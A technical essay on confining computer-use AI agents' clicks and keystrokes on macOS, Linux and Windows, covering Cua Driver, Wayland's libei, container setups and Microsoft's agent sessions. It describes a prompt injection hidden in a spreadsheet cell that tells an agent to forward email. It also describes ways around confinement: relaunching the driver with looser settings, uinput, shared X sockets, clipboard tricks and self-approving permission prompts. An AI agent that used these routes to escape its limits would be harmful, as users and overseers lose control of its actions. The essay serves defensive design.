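Many games, and some 3D programs such as Blender, only accept clicks that come through the shared hardware stream after a pointer movement. Events addressed to a single process don't reach them, so the driver has to bring the program to the foreground, click normally, and then switch back to the program the user was in.

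Besides breaking the promise not to disturb the user, this fallback can misdirect input. While the window is in front, the agent's click can reach the wrong target, as any session-wide click can, and the game can receive the user's typing. Cua's *Known limits*, which covers version 0.1, gives the interruption as a frame or two. At 60 frames a second, two frames take about 0.03 seconds, so someone typing five characters a second would lose a keystroke to the game on roughly one foreground click in six (5 × 2/60 ≈ 0.17).

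An action can reach the right program and still fail. In version 0.1, a right-click on web content in Chrome arrived as a left-click, so an agent trying to open a link's menu would follow the link instead. Pressing Return in a minimised window could report success without submitting the text.

### What Cua Driver guarantees

Until recently, Cua recommended keeping agents in virtual machines or containers and didn't encourage users to install its control software on their own desktops. Cua Driver is its attempt to let agents work on the user's desktop. The agent's harness still runs the model, and the driver turns each proposed step into an observation or an action.

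Cua requires every input call to specify a target. The target is normally a window, identified by a process ID and a window number, and the coordinates refer to a screenshot of that window. In the first release, a pixel click could specify a process without a window. A call can also target the whole display, but then the driver uses ordinary foreground input.

If a target is malformed or ambiguous, the call fails before the driver sends anything. When an agent selects a control, it gets a token for that control from the driver's latest inspection of the window. If the token is out of date, the driver blocks the action and the agent has to inspect the window again.

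The driver applies the same rule on Linux under Wayland, where it often can't direct raw keystrokes to a background window. Even if the driver knows where the window is, the compositor may not send input to it. In that case the driver refuses to send the keystrokes, because they could go to the wrong program.

For each action, the driver reports whether it could confirm the effect. It checks only by reading the result back through the accessibility interface, where some programs show a change they haven't made. When a method appears to have failed, the driver recommends the next one, moving from an accessibility action to a background click, then to browser tools for web pages, and finally to the foreground. The first attempt may have worked, though, so an agent that retries a Pay button may pay twice. Cua therefore tells agents to look at the window again after any unconfirmed action.

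An optional extension handles games, remote desktops and other programs that don't describe their controls. It divides a screenshot into labelled regions, and the agent chooses one to click. Each click must include the screenshot's identifier. The driver rejects the click if the screenshot is more than 60 seconds old or if an earlier action has used it.

The expiry rule applies only to these clicks, and it does little about the observation-to-action gap. The average gaps that Xu and Qian and colleagues measured were all under 16 seconds, well inside the limit. On a Mac, dividing up the screenshot adds 2 to 2.5 seconds. The rule stops an agent from acting on a screenshot several minutes old, but the agent can still click the wrong place if a button moves while the model is processing a recent one.

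Cua tests each supported action on sample programs in a real desktop session. A test passes only if the program's own state changes. For background actions, the focus, window order and pointer must also stay unchanged. These are the developer's own tests, and they check whether the driver disturbs the user, not whether it can keep an agent away from other programs.

### Addressing a process is not confinement to it

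Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a column in a spreadsheet. The agent's call specifies the spreadsheet's process and window, so the click gets there even if the user opens something else in the meantime. Now suppose one of the cells contains an instruction for agents to forward the user's latest email. If the model obeys, its next call specifies the mail program's process and window, and the driver, in its default mode, delivers that click too.

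The default mode allows this because each call chooses its own target and nothing ties a session to one program. According to Cua's *Set permissions*, this "standard" mode lets an agent observe any window or the whole desktop, and click and type, without asking the user. The process ID and window number don't grant permission to act, and the driver will list the available windows on request. The driver has the same weakness as Hardy's compiler, because the authority comes from its own Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions, which cover the whole desktop.

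The same permissions let the agent read other programs. Withholding Screen Recording wouldn't prevent this, because the driver could still read the names and contents of controls through Accessibility. An agent that never clicks outside the spreadsheet could still read an open message in the mail program and pass it to the model.

Cua's "bounded" mode comes much closer to confinement. Whoever starts the driver must supply a manifest, a file listing the tools, applications and folders that the agent may use. The driver allows anything on the list without a prompt and denies everything else. A manifest for the spreadsheet task would list that one application and rule out capturing the full display or clicking by screen coordinates. If the agent then tried to use the mail program's process ID, the driver would return an error because the resource is outside the manifest.

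The driver reads these settings only when it starts, so an agent can't change them with a tool call, and even the user has to restart the driver for a change to take effect. If bounded mode lacks its manifest or the approval for it, the driver doesn't start, which is safer than falling back to the default. The manifest must expire after a set time, and the user can revoke one session or suspend the whole driver, much as an owner can with Miller and colleagues' forwarder.

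This is still a policy check, because the driver could operate the mail program. But the check runs outside the model and covers every call to the driver, so a persuasive web page can't talk its way past it. Its weak points are elsewhere:

- Cua places other programs running under the same user account outside the boundary. An agent that also has an unrestricted shell could start another copy of the driver with looser settings.
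- A second copy already running in standard mode can type into any window, including those that the first copy is supposed to protect.
- The manifest works by application. An agent confined to a mail program can still read and send all the mail.

The unrestricted shell is probably the most common of these problems, because coding agents usually have one. Cua even lets agents that have only a shell use the driver by running it as a command. If an agent can launch the driver itself, fixing the driver's permissions at launch doesn't confine the agent.

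### Permission for one app or for a pair of apps

macOS itself could enforce the limit if its permissions named a target as well as a sender. For clicks and keystrokes, they don't. Apple defines the Accessibility permission as letting an app control the Mac through the accessibility interfaces, and a related permission, Post Event, as letting it send events to the system event stream. Each applies to the app that does the controlling, with no list of apps it may control.

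In the Apple developer forum thread *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post*, an Apple support engineer explains that Post Event and Accessibility are separate privileges that both appear under "Accessibility" in the system's settings. Users therefore have trouble telling from the settings whether a program can only post clicks or can also inspect other programs' controls. Only Post Event is compatible with Apple's App Sandbox, the restricted environment that the Mac App Store requires.

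Apple Events are messages that one program sends another to run a command the receiving program supports, such as creating an email. People usually send them with AppleScript. Before macOS Mojave, any program outside the sandbox could use them to collect private data or send mail in the user's name, according to Scripting OS X's *Avoiding AppleScript Security and Privacy Requests* (2020). Since Mojave, a process needs approval for each program it sends them to.

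| macOS permission | What the approval names | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Post Event | The sending app | Adding mouse and keyboard events to the system's stream |
| Accessibility | The controlling app | Reading and operating other apps' controls |
| Screen Recording | The recording app | Capturing what is on the display |
| Apple Events | The sending app and the receiving app | Sending scripted commands to that receiver |

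Companies that manage their employees' Macs can grant some of these permissions in advance, and the settings show the same contrast. Microsoft's *macOSPrivacyAccessControlItem resource type* has a single switch for Post Event but a list of allowed receivers for Apple Events. Jamf, which makes Mac management software, asks administrators in *Pre-Approval of Apple Events* to identify the sending and receiving programs by their code requirements, which are conditions on a program's digital signature, so another program can't gain access just by using the same name.

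An agent needs a separate approval for each program it commands through Apple Events, so commanding 20 programs takes 20 approvals. One Accessibility approval covers all 20, along with every program that has no scripting commands. Agent developers rely on Accessibility because of this broad reach, which also makes it hard to confine.

An Apple Events approval lets one app control another, so it is only as narrow as what the receiving app can do. An agent approved to control Mail can send any message to anyone. One approved to control Terminal can run any shell command, which gives it access to much more than one program. However, macOS enforces the approval for each pair of sending and receiving apps, so neither a mistake by the model nor a fault in the agent's own permission code can change it. macOS does not enforce the app lists in Claude Code, Codex or Cua Driver in this way.

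A permission's reach also depends on which program holds it. Anthropic tells users who run Claude Code in a terminal and have trouble with Screen Recording to check that the terminal has the permission. macOS generally treats a command as acting on behalf of the terminal that started it, so other commands run from that terminal may also be able to record the screen. Cua avoids this by keeping the permissions with a separate background app, but that app then acts for any of the user's programs that can call it.

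In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, another thread on Apple's forum, a developer reports that a test version of macOS 27 renamed the Accessibility setting "Device Control and Data Access", which better describes the permission's scope. Others complain that employees can now switch off access that their company had granted in advance. An Apple engineer replies that this is intentional, because Apple wants the user to be in control.

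That control depends on a person answering the prompt. OpenAI prevents Codex from approving security and privacy prompts. Cua's *Quickstart* allows an exception on machines that the user operates, such as test servers. If the user authorises it in the task, the agent can connect through the machine's remote-desktop service and click Allow for Cua Driver. Cua's instructions require the agent to approve only prompts that name Cua Driver and to log each approval. But a remote-desktop connection usually lets the agent click any button on the screen, so this restriction depends partly on the model following the instructions while the agent is gaining access to the whole desktop.

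## Linux: brokered input under Wayland and private displays in containers

How an agent's harness sends input on Linux depends on the display system. Under X, any program connected to the display can send clicks and keystrokes to the others. Under Wayland, the harness usually sends input through a broker that asks the user for permission first. Neither system confines the agent to one window, so developers often give it a private display with only the programs it needs.

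### What one program can do to another under X

Any program connected to the X server, called a client, can list the open windows, capture what they show and record the keys the user presses in them. It can also generate input for them in two ways.

The first is XSendEvent, a request to deliver an event to a particular window. The server sets a flag called send_event on the delivered event, and the sender can't clear it, so the receiving program can tell that the event is synthetic. Some programs ignore such events. The terminal program xterm does so by default, since otherwise any client could type commands into it. But each receiving program decides whether to check the flag, and some never do.

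With XTEST, an extension to X, the client supplies a key, a button or a pointer movement but no window, and the server routes the event by focus and pointer position, as it would for a physical device. The event carries no send_event flag, so xterm accepts it. The command-line tool xdotool, which agents often use, normally uses XTEST but switches to XSendEvent if the caller names a window.

A harness on X therefore has to choose between XSendEvent, which can send input to a specific target but may not work, and a method that works but can't specify a target. XSendEvent also doesn't confine the agent to its target, and neither does posting to a process ID on a Mac.

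### Asking the compositor

Wayland's core protocol has no request that lets one client send input to another. This closed the hole in X, but it left remote-desktop tools, automation software and programs that share one keyboard between two computers without a standard method. The library *libei* (for "emulated input") supplies one. Hutterer explained in *RFC* (2020), a message to Wayland's developers, that the main idea is a separate channel for emulated input. The compositor can then identify emulated input and the client that sent it, and can ignore that input.

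A client normally reaches this channel through a portal, a service that does things outside an application's sandbox on its behalf. Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* documents the portal in question (Flatpak is a system for packaging and sandboxing Linux applications). For an agent's click, the sequence is as follows:

1. The harness creates a session and lists the kinds of device it wants, such as a keyboard, a pointer or a touchscreen. If it gives no list, the request covers all of them.
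2. The portal typically shows a dialog in which the user chooses what to share. The same session can include a view of the screen and access to the clipboard, which the harness has to request separately.
3. The harness asks for a connection, which it can do only once per session. The portal returns a file descriptor for a socket that leads to the compositor.
4. The compositor offers virtual devices over that socket. Each one starts out paused, and the harness can't use it until the compositor resumes it.
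5. The harness announces that it is about to send events, moves the pointer, and presses and releases the button. The compositor handles these events much as it handles a physical mouse and passes them to a window as ordinary Wayland input.

The descriptor in the third step works much like Hardy's capability. The portal has no influence after handing over the descriptor, so the compositor must enforce any later limit.

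The compositor can show a warning in the task bar while emulated input is active, discard that input while a password prompt has focus, and pause every emulated device when the screen locks. Pausing a device also releases any key or button it was holding. Otherwise, an agent stopped halfway through a keyboard shortcut could leave the Control key pressed and change the meaning of the user's next keystroke.

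According to the *EI Protocol documentation*, programs that receive libei events can't distinguish them from those of a real device. This makes libei more dependable than XSendEvent, because no program can reject the agent's clicks as synthetic. But a banking program also can't require that a click come from a person.

### Devices and rectangles, but not windows

The protocol has no way to grant an agent access to only one window, such as the spreadsheet a user wants it to work in. *ei_device*, the specification of a virtual device, has no field for a window. Instead, a device that accepts screen coordinates has one or more regions, each a rectangle with a position and a size.

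Suppose the compositor gives the agent a single region that matches the spreadsheet's window, 800 pixels wide and 600 high, with its top-left corner at (400, 300). The region's right edge is at x = 1200, so a movement to (1300, 350) falls outside it, and the compositor silently discards the movement, as *ei_pointer_absolute* specifies. But if a mail window opens on top of the spreadsheet and covers (500, 350), the mail program receives any click the agent makes there, because that point is still inside the region.

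Silently discarding movements outside the region can misplace clicks, because the rule doesn't cover button presses, which are separate events. If the harness tries to move the pointer outside the region and then presses the button, the press may take effect wherever the pointer already was. To avoid this, the harness has to check the bounds itself and drop the whole click if the point is outside them.

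A compositor could come closer to binding input to one window without any change to the protocol, because region coordinates don't have to match the real screen. It may, for example, present a 4K monitor as a region of 1920 by 1080 pixels and convert each point privately. In the same way, it could tie a region to one window and deliver the agent's clicks there, even when another window covers it. Flatpak's *org.freedesktop.impl.portal.ScreenCast* describes an identifier for matching a region with a screen-sharing stream. The harness can use it to find the region that belongs to the stream it is receiving, but the identifier doesn't require the compositor to send clicks to the window shown in that stream.

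A region can't restrict keystrokes, because they have no coordinates and go to whatever has focus. The harness can't easily check where they will land, because a libei client receives no information about focus and a Wayland client usually can't query it. The safe course is to refuse to type, as Cua Driver does for many background windows under Wayland.

A libei grant therefore combines limits of different strength. If the user doesn't share a keyboard, the agent has no device for sending keystrokes, whatever the model outputs, though it may still be able to click the keys of an on-screen keyboard. The region similarly limits pointer positions, but it applies to an area of the screen rather than a program. Discarding input at password prompts is a policy check that works only if the compositor recognises the prompt.

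The user's consent can also outlast the task, because the portal lets an application request permission for one session, for as long as the application runs, or until the user revokes it. The user also can't always be sure which program is requesting permission. In a reply on the same mailing list, Hutterer pointed out that Flatpak gives a sandboxed application an identity that is hard to fake, while anything a program outside a sandbox reports about itself is unverifiable. A coding agent that the user starts from a terminal usually runs outside a sandbox.

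Portal support varies between desktops. As of July 2024, *Tracking issue for portal support* listed it as merged in mutter, GNOME's compositor, and as not planned in wlroots, a library used by several smaller compositors. A separate Wayland extension lets clients create a virtual keyboard. If a compositor offers this extension to every client, a program can type without going through the portal.

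Older X programs run under Wayland through a compatibility server called Xwayland. Hutterer described work that sends their XTEST requests through libei and the portal, so that an old automation tool needs the same consent as a new one. This governs what X programs can send to the rest of the desktop, but programs that share one Xwayland server can still observe each other and send each other events.

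### Going around the broker with uinput

A program can bypass the portal by creating virtual keyboards and mice through /dev/uinput. The compositor reads their events alongside those of the physical devices, and *libei* describes them as effectively identical to physical devices. They work under any display system and even on a text console, where no compositor is running. An agent that uses them can send input without a consent dialog, and no region limits where it can click.

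| Route | What the sender specifies | Who can tell it from physical input | What the sender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSendEvent | An event and a window | The receiving program | A connection to the X server |
| XTEST | A key, a button or a movement | Nobody, in a useful way | A connection to the X server |
| libei | An event on a device the compositor has offered | The compositor | The user's consent, when it connects through the portal |
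| uinput | An event on a device the sender has created | Nobody, reliably | Write access to /dev/uinput |

On most systems, only the administrator account can write to /dev/uinput. To make an automation tool work under Wayland, a user may give their own account access to the device, which lets every program running under that account type into any window. An agent that can run commands as administrator already has this access.

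A broker can use the same device safely. The libei project includes a demonstration server that holds /dev/uinput itself and gives clients only a socket, so the server can filter what they send. Such a server still needs a way to decide which clients to accept, which the project leaves to the implementer.

### A display with nothing else on it

A developer can give an agent its own display instead of restricting what it does on the user's. Xvfb, short for X virtual framebuffer, is an X server that draws into memory and has no monitor, keyboard or mouse attached. A program started with its display setting pointed at Xvfb opens its windows there. An XTEST click at (500, 350) still goes to whatever is at that point, but it can only hit windows on the private display. If only one program runs there, X's lack of separation between programs matters much less.

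Under Wayland, a nested compositor has the same effect. It runs as an ordinary program and draws a complete display inside one of the user's windows or in memory. Android can create a comparable virtual display with its own input devices.

A private display also deals with the most dangerous form of the observation-to-action gap, because a call or message that arrives on the user's desktop while the model is working can't cover the agent's target. The target program can still open its own dialog during the gap, and the agent may then click on that. If the program closes, the click lands on an empty background and does nothing, provided the display was set up for only that program. On a private display with a full desktop, the same click might open a file manager.

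A private display separates input but does not isolate the programs themselves. If the agent's commands run under the user's account, they can usually read the user's files. They can also connect to the user's own display, because on X any program can change the setting that selects its display. A container prevents both by giving its programs their own view of files, processes and network connections. But it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which makes escape harder, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start.

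### Two containers and a bridge

*VISUALSKILL* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether illustrated manuals help agents use unfamiliar software. Its test setup also works well as a confined action channel. One container holds Xvfb and the target application, such as LibreOffice or the image editor GIMP. A second holds the agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. An HTTP bridge connects the two containers.

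The agent acts on the desktop through a tool with eleven actions. Nine operate the mouse or keyboard, one takes a screenshot, and one returns the pointer's position. The bridge forwards each action to the desktop container, which carries it out. The screenshots may be smaller than the screen, so the tool's server scales the model's coordinates back up before the click. No action has a parameter for choosing another display. The keyboard is unrestricted, but a shortcut that opens a terminal would open it inside the desktop container, if that container has a terminal.

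The agent's container has no desktop of its own. It has the task's workspace and the manual, both mounted read-only, and Claude Code's usual tools for reading and writing files. Before each task, the desktop container returns to a clean snapshot. In one test, an agent looking for the Save button at the bottom of a dialog clicked the title bar instead and closed LibreOffice. The mistake affected only that task, but on a person's own computer it could have lost them unsaved work.

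Separate displays also let agents work in parallel. To write part of each manual, the researchers divided an application's interface into eight regions and had a worker agent explore each one in its own container. Claude Code on a Mac, by contrast, lets only one session control the screen at a time.

Splitting the agent from the desktop also lets an operator cut the desktop container off from everything except the bridge. The agent's container needs an outside connection to reach the model on Anthropic's servers, but LibreOffice doesn't. With the desktop isolated, a macro in a hostile document couldn't send data out directly. The document's contents can still leak, as in Lampson's confinement problem, because the agent sends screenshots to the model and may have other network tools.

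The design is easier to apply to a benchmark than to a person's work. Each benchmark task starts from a known state with sample documents, and resetting the container doesn't destroy anyone's work. A user who wants help with an open spreadsheet and a logged-in browser has to get both into the container first.

### Copying a live desktop

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a copy of the user's running desktop. The user's workspace already runs in a container. Before the agent starts, TClone makes a second container from it, with the same programs open in the same state. The agent works in the copy while the user carries on in the original. The user can then keep or discard the agent's work.

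Each copy has to include its own display server. If the applications ran in a container but drew their windows through the host's X or Wayland server, the window state, input and clipboard would remain on the host. Huang and colleagues note that restoring such a container would leave it out of sync with its own windows. The problem for confinement is that the agent's input would still pass through the user's display. TClone runs a Wayland compositor inside every container and shows the desktop over an encrypted web connection, so each copy has a separate pointer, clipboard and input stream.

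Copying a whole desktop used to be slow because the standard tool, CRIU, saves the state of running Linux programs to storage and then restores it. TClone freezes the programs only long enough to record how they are arranged, then lets the original and the copy share memory. When either one changes a page, the kernel gives it a private version of that page. A background process saves a permanent record later.

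Huang and colleagues measured the cost on a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory:

| With 16 copies running | CRIU | TClone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to copy | Over 50 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| Memory used | About 14 GB | About 9 GB |

TClone was up to 4.9 times as fast as copying a full virtual machine. On complete agent tasks, which include the model's response time, it was at most 1.9 times as fast as virtual machines and 1.5 times as fast as CRIU. These speeds depend on changes to how the Linux kernel handles memory. The kernel also keeps the containers apart, so a mistake in those changes could let one copy affect another.

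The same study measured how much of a Linux system an agent uses. Programs on an unrestricted machine had access to more than 400 system calls (requests to the kernel, such as opening a file) and over 100,000 files. On tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, agents and people used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, an agent would not have access to the rest.

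TClone tries to confine the agent with a profile for each application. It records the system calls, files and devices that the application uses while a person operates it, and the kernel then limits the agent's copy of the application to those. The agent doesn't help write the profile, so a hostile instruction can't widen it. The recordings miss some of what agents do, because agents run Python scripts and tools such as xdotool that people rarely use. Huang and colleagues also found that tasks such as installing software or changing system settings need a separate policy, because they touch too many parts of the system.

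The file restriction probably protects more than the system call restriction. A quarter of the calls is still enough to open files, start programs and use the network, since ordinary desktop software needs to do all of these. Keeping an agent away from SSH keys and private folders stops it from stealing or damaging them.

A profile doesn't help as much with a browser. The copy contains the user's logged-in sessions, some of them already in the browser's memory, and the browser needs them to work. TClone closes connections to outside servers when it makes a copy, but the browser can open new ones and continue as the same user. Discarding the copy doesn't recall an email the agent sent from it. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the network or requiring approval before anything leaves, and they don't claim to undo outside effects.

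Keeping the result also carries some risk. TClone can replace the user's workspace with the agent's copy or merge files from one into the other, and it asks for approval when changes conflict or involve sensitive locations. If the agent enters a wrong figure in a spreadsheet that nobody else has edited, there is no conflict, so the error could reach the user's files without anyone looking at it.

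### Ways the boundary reopens

People who run agents in containers often add connections to the host for convenience. Some of these undo the separation completely.

A mounted display socket is the most direct way for an agent to reach outside its container. To show a container's windows on the user's screen, people often share the host's X socket with the container, along with permission to connect. The agent's programs then become clients of the user's own X server and can watch and control every other window on it, despite the container. Sharing a Wayland socket is less dangerous because ordinary Wayland clients can't send each other input, although the socket also exposes any extra protocols the compositor offers. Passing /dev/uinput into the container is as bad as sharing the X socket because the input devices created through it belong to the host's kernel.

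Shared folders also let an agent's actions affect the host, but more slowly. If the agent can write to a project folder on the host, it can change a build script that the user later runs outside the container, with the user's full authority. Mounting the folder read-only, as Jiang, An and colleagues did, prevents this. The agent can still read a password file in the folder, so the choice of folder matters as much as the write permission.

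The person watching an agent may have turned on clipboard sharing without noticing. People usually view a private display through a remote-desktop program, and many of these synchronise the user's clipboard with the display's. If the user copies a password on their own computer, the agent's side can read it. In the other direction, a program in the container can place a command on the clipboard, and the user may paste it into a terminal, thinking they copied it earlier. Synchronising only from the agent to the user protects the password but not the terminal. It is safer to switch synchronisation off and move text through a file that the user can inspect.

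By default, a Docker container can connect to the internet and often to other machines on the user's local network, where a printer, a storage device or a test database may accept commands without a password. A private display does not restrict this traffic, because a program in the container can send it without using the display. Anyone who can connect to the bridge can operate the agent's desktop, so the bridge should accept connections only from the agent's container.

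## Windows: window messages, integrity levels and separate agent sessions

Windows can restrict an agent's input at several levels, from a single window to a whole logon session. Each boundary narrower than the session has a gap. One does not affect the clipboard, and another does not affect synthetic clicks. For agents that click and type on a person's PC, Microsoft relies on the session, the widest boundary within one copy of Windows.

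### Session-wide input and messages to one window

A harness on Windows usually clicks and types by calling SendInput, which adds events to the same input stream as the user's mouse and keyboard. Windows then uses the pointer position and keyboard focus to choose which window receives them. The events in one call stay together, so the user's typing can't break up a word sent in a single call. But SendInput doesn't release keys that the user is holding down. If the user is holding Control when the agent types a "w", many programs close the current tab or document.

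PostMessage is narrower. The caller supplies a window handle, the number by which Windows identifies a window, and Windows puts the message in the queue of the program thread that created the window. A press of the left mouse button is one kind of message. It carries a point measured from the top-left corner of the window's interior. For a Save button at (100, 50), the harness packs the coordinates into one number, with y in the upper 16 bits and x in the lower 16:

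50 × 65,536 + 100 = 3,276,900.

This number contains no screen position, so the click still reaches the window even if the user has moved or covered it. In many older programs, the button is a small window with its own handle, so the harness has to post the click to that handle and measure the point from the button's corner.

Any program on the desktop can list the open windows and use their handles, so a handle isn't a capability. If the target has closed, PostMessage normally returns an error and the channel fails closed. But Windows reuses handles, so the target's handle may identify a different window by the time the model answers seconds later. Checking which process owns the handle just before posting reduces this risk.

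Posted messages also don't work everywhere. Bonacci (2026) reports in *Inside Windows computer-use* that web content in Chromium, the basis of Chrome and Edge, ignores posted clicks, as do buttons in programs built with the GTK toolkit. These need SendInput, which may require bringing the program to the front. Cua Driver returns an error instead of doing this unasked, but the caller can then request foreground input for that action. The error therefore protects the user from unexpected interruptions but doesn't confine the agent.

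### The shatter attacks

In August 2002, the security researcher Kristin Paget showed that a user without administrator rights could take over a Windows machine by sending messages to a window. Her target was an antivirus program that ran with full system privileges but had a window on the user's desktop. The attack, which she called "shatter", worked as follows:

1. A message to a text box in the antivirus window raised the limit on how much text it could hold.
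2. Another message pasted machine code into the box, which placed the code in the antivirus program's memory.
3. A timer message made the program run it. Timer messages can carry the address of a function for the recipient to call, and Paget supplied the address of her code.

The antivirus program was a confused deputy, since it ran her code with its own privileges. Microsoft at first replied that programs on one desktop were peers by design, and that privileged services shouldn't open windows there. In December 2002 it released a patch that stopped Windows from calling timer functions the program hadn't registered. The patch didn't fix the general problem, because other kinds of message could also carry addresses.

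An agent's channel can have the same flaw even if it reaches only one window. Besides delivering clicks and keystrokes, window messages can close a window, replace the text in a field or trigger a menu command directly. A broker can keep the agent from sending these other messages by accepting only requests such as "click here" and building the messages itself.

### Integrity levels

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007, added User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) to stop a program from sending input or most messages to a window at a higher integrity level than its own. Every process has an integrity level. Ordinary programs run at medium, programs the user starts as an administrator run at high, and some sandboxed programs run at low.

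A harness running at medium integrity can't click in an administrator's terminal, whatever the model outputs. SendInput doesn't report that UIPI blocked the click, so the agent may discover the failure only in its next screenshot. Windows makes an exception for assistive software such as on-screen keyboards. A signed program installed in a protected folder can request the right to operate higher-integrity windows. If a harness has this right, the model controlling it can in practice operate those windows too.

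UIPI doesn't restrict input between programs at the same integrity level. A user's spreadsheet, mail program and browser window normally all run at medium, so a stray click meant for one can reach another. UIPI also doesn't cover the clipboard, so text from an agent at medium can reach an administrator's terminal if the user pastes it there.

A developer could instead run the harness and its target at low integrity, which would keep the agent's input out of the user's ordinary programs. But the target then couldn't write to most of the user's files, and many programs don't work properly that way. Low integrity doesn't prevent reading by default, so the agent could still open the user's documents unless something else stopped it.

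### Limits on a group of processes

A job is a group of processes that Windows manages together. Programs started by a process in the job normally join it too, so an agent can't escape simply by launching a shell. Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_UI_RESTRICTIONS structure (winnt.h)* lists the interface limits that developers can set for a job. One stops processes in the job from using window handles that belong to processes outside it. Two others separately block reading from the clipboard and writing to it, so a developer can let an agent copy out a result without letting it read what the user has copied. Another stops processes in the job from creating desktops or switching between them.

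A process outside the job can make an exception to the limit on handles by granting the job the use of a particular handle. Processes inside the job can't grant it any others. Such a grant is close to what Hardy calls a capability. A broker could use one to let an agent post messages to the spreadsheet's window and to no other window outside the job.

However, SendInput doesn't take a handle, and none of the listed limits mentions it, so an agent in such a job could apparently still send a session-wide click to the mail program. Running the agent at low integrity would block that click, but it would also block most messages to the spreadsheet. It is simpler to keep the agent's process off the user's desktop and let a broker hold the handle. If requests to the broker have no field for choosing a window, the agent can click only in the window the broker has chosen. This works only if the spreadsheet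 accepts posted messages.

### Desktops, window stations and sessions

In Windows, a desktop is a surface with its own set of windows. The sign-in screen and, by default, the administrator approval prompt appear on a separate desktop from the user's programs. Window messages can't pass between desktops. Only one desktop in a session receives mouse and keyboard input at a time, and SendInput fails when a program on another desktop calls it. An agent on the user's desktop therefore can't press Yes on the administrator prompt.

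A hidden second desktop would protect the user's windows from an agent in the same way. But the harness couldn't use SendInput there either, so it would have to rely on posted messages or accessibility actions, with the gaps Bonacci describes.

Each desktop belongs to a *window station*, and all desktops in a station share its clipboard. A second station has a separate clipboard, but only one station in each session can show windows to a person and receive input. Windows controls access to desktops and window stations by account. A program running as the user can ordinarily open and attach to the user's desktop, so a hidden desktop confines an agent only if the agent also has a different account or reduced rights.

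A session contains a full set of these objects, including a window station that can receive input. Windows creates a session when a person signs in, and two people connected to the same server through Remote Desktop each have their own. An agent in a separate session can use SendInput normally if that session has an active desktop, and the events stay within the session.

| Boundary | Does it stop SendInput? | Does it stop window messages? | Does it separate the clipboard? |
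|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity level | Only to higher-level programs | Mostly, to higher-level programs | No |
| Job limits | Apparently not | To windows outside the job, except those granted | They can block reading, writing or both |
| Separate desktop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate window station | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for desktops and stations assume that the agent can't attach itself to the user's.

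Since Vista, Windows has run services in a separate session, Session 0, so that a privileged service no longer shares a desktop with the user. Bonacci notes that an agent harness started over a remote shell or as a service can land in Session 0, where it has no windows to operate. Cua Driver solves this with a background program in the user's session that takes commands through a named pipe, a channel between processes. An agent in another session can then click on the user's desktop if the pipe accepts its commands. Anyone relying on a session boundary therefore also has to check for such helpers.

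### An account and a workspace for the agent

Microsoft announced its first design of this kind in October 2025, together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows programs. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent gets a standard account separate from the user's and works in an "agent workspace" with its own desktop. The user can watch its progress and take over.

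Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the workspace as a separate Windows session, which Microsoft considers more efficient for common work than a full virtual machine. It began reaching Windows Insiders, who test early versions, in November 2025. Windows treats the agent so literally as another user that, in one known fault, someone shutting down the PC during an active Copilot conversation could see a warning that somebody else was still using it.

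The separate account matters as much as the separate session because Windows controls file access by account. An agent with its own account starts with limited access to the user's profile folder, and Windows can record the agent's actions under that account.

The preview was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so enabled it for everyone who used the device. At first, this also let agents request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. A December 2025 update let users choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The choice covers all six folders as a group, so a user who wants an agent's help with one report in Documents must also give it access to the other five folders. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes policies that let a company's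 administrators enable or disable the workspace.

Windows runs some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers in the same kind of session. MCP is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and agents call these servers as tools. By default, a contained server can't directly reach the user's windows, settings or credentials. But the user grants file access to the host application, the one they talk to, and not to each server. If they let a photo organiser read their files, a weather tool in the same host gets the same access. Contained servers can also connect to the internet.

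Some servers don't run in the agent session. In the preview, Windows could contain only servers in its own packaged format, so an administrator's choice of packaging rules affects what a tool can reach.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026, Microsoft introduced a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer writes a policy for a piece of code, and the operating system enforces it with one of several kinds of container. A sample in the project's repository runs one line of Python with outgoing network access turned off and a 30-second time limit. Developers can therefore set permissions for each run, which is closer to least privilege than a single approval for everything an application may ever do.

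Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two kinds of isolation for the first preview. *Process isolation* keeps code in the user's environment but restricts the files and network addresses it can use. *Session isolation* gives the agent its own account and separates it from the user's desktop, clipboard, interface and input devices. Microsoft presents this as a defence against fake interfaces, injected input and data leaking between sessions.

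The preview supported only "non-interactive sessions". Microsoft didn't define the term in the announcement, but on Windows it usually means a session in which programs have no desktop that takes mouse and keyboard input. If Microsoft meant this, the preview suited long-running background work but not an agent that had to click through a spreadsheet. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) still reported the restriction in July.

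The June code was also weaker than the announcement suggested. In the repository, Microsoft warned that some policies were too permissive and told users not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. On Windows, the code couldn't yet block outgoing connections or filter them by host, although the announced design included network restrictions. Session isolation required an experimental setting and a test version of Windows. By contrast, Microsoft had said it would defend the boundaries underlying the earlier agent workspace under its usual security policy.

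MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that the session containers now have a graphical environment where agents can operate applications, with a desktop and clipboard separate from the user's. This suggests that the containers are no longer restricted to non-interactive sessions.

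Process containers on Windows use AppContainer, an older sandbox that runs programs at a low integrity level. UIPI should therefore stop code in the container from clicking in the user's ordinary programs, even though the container has no session of its own. The policy format in the June repository also had controls for the clipboard, the display and access to graphical interfaces.

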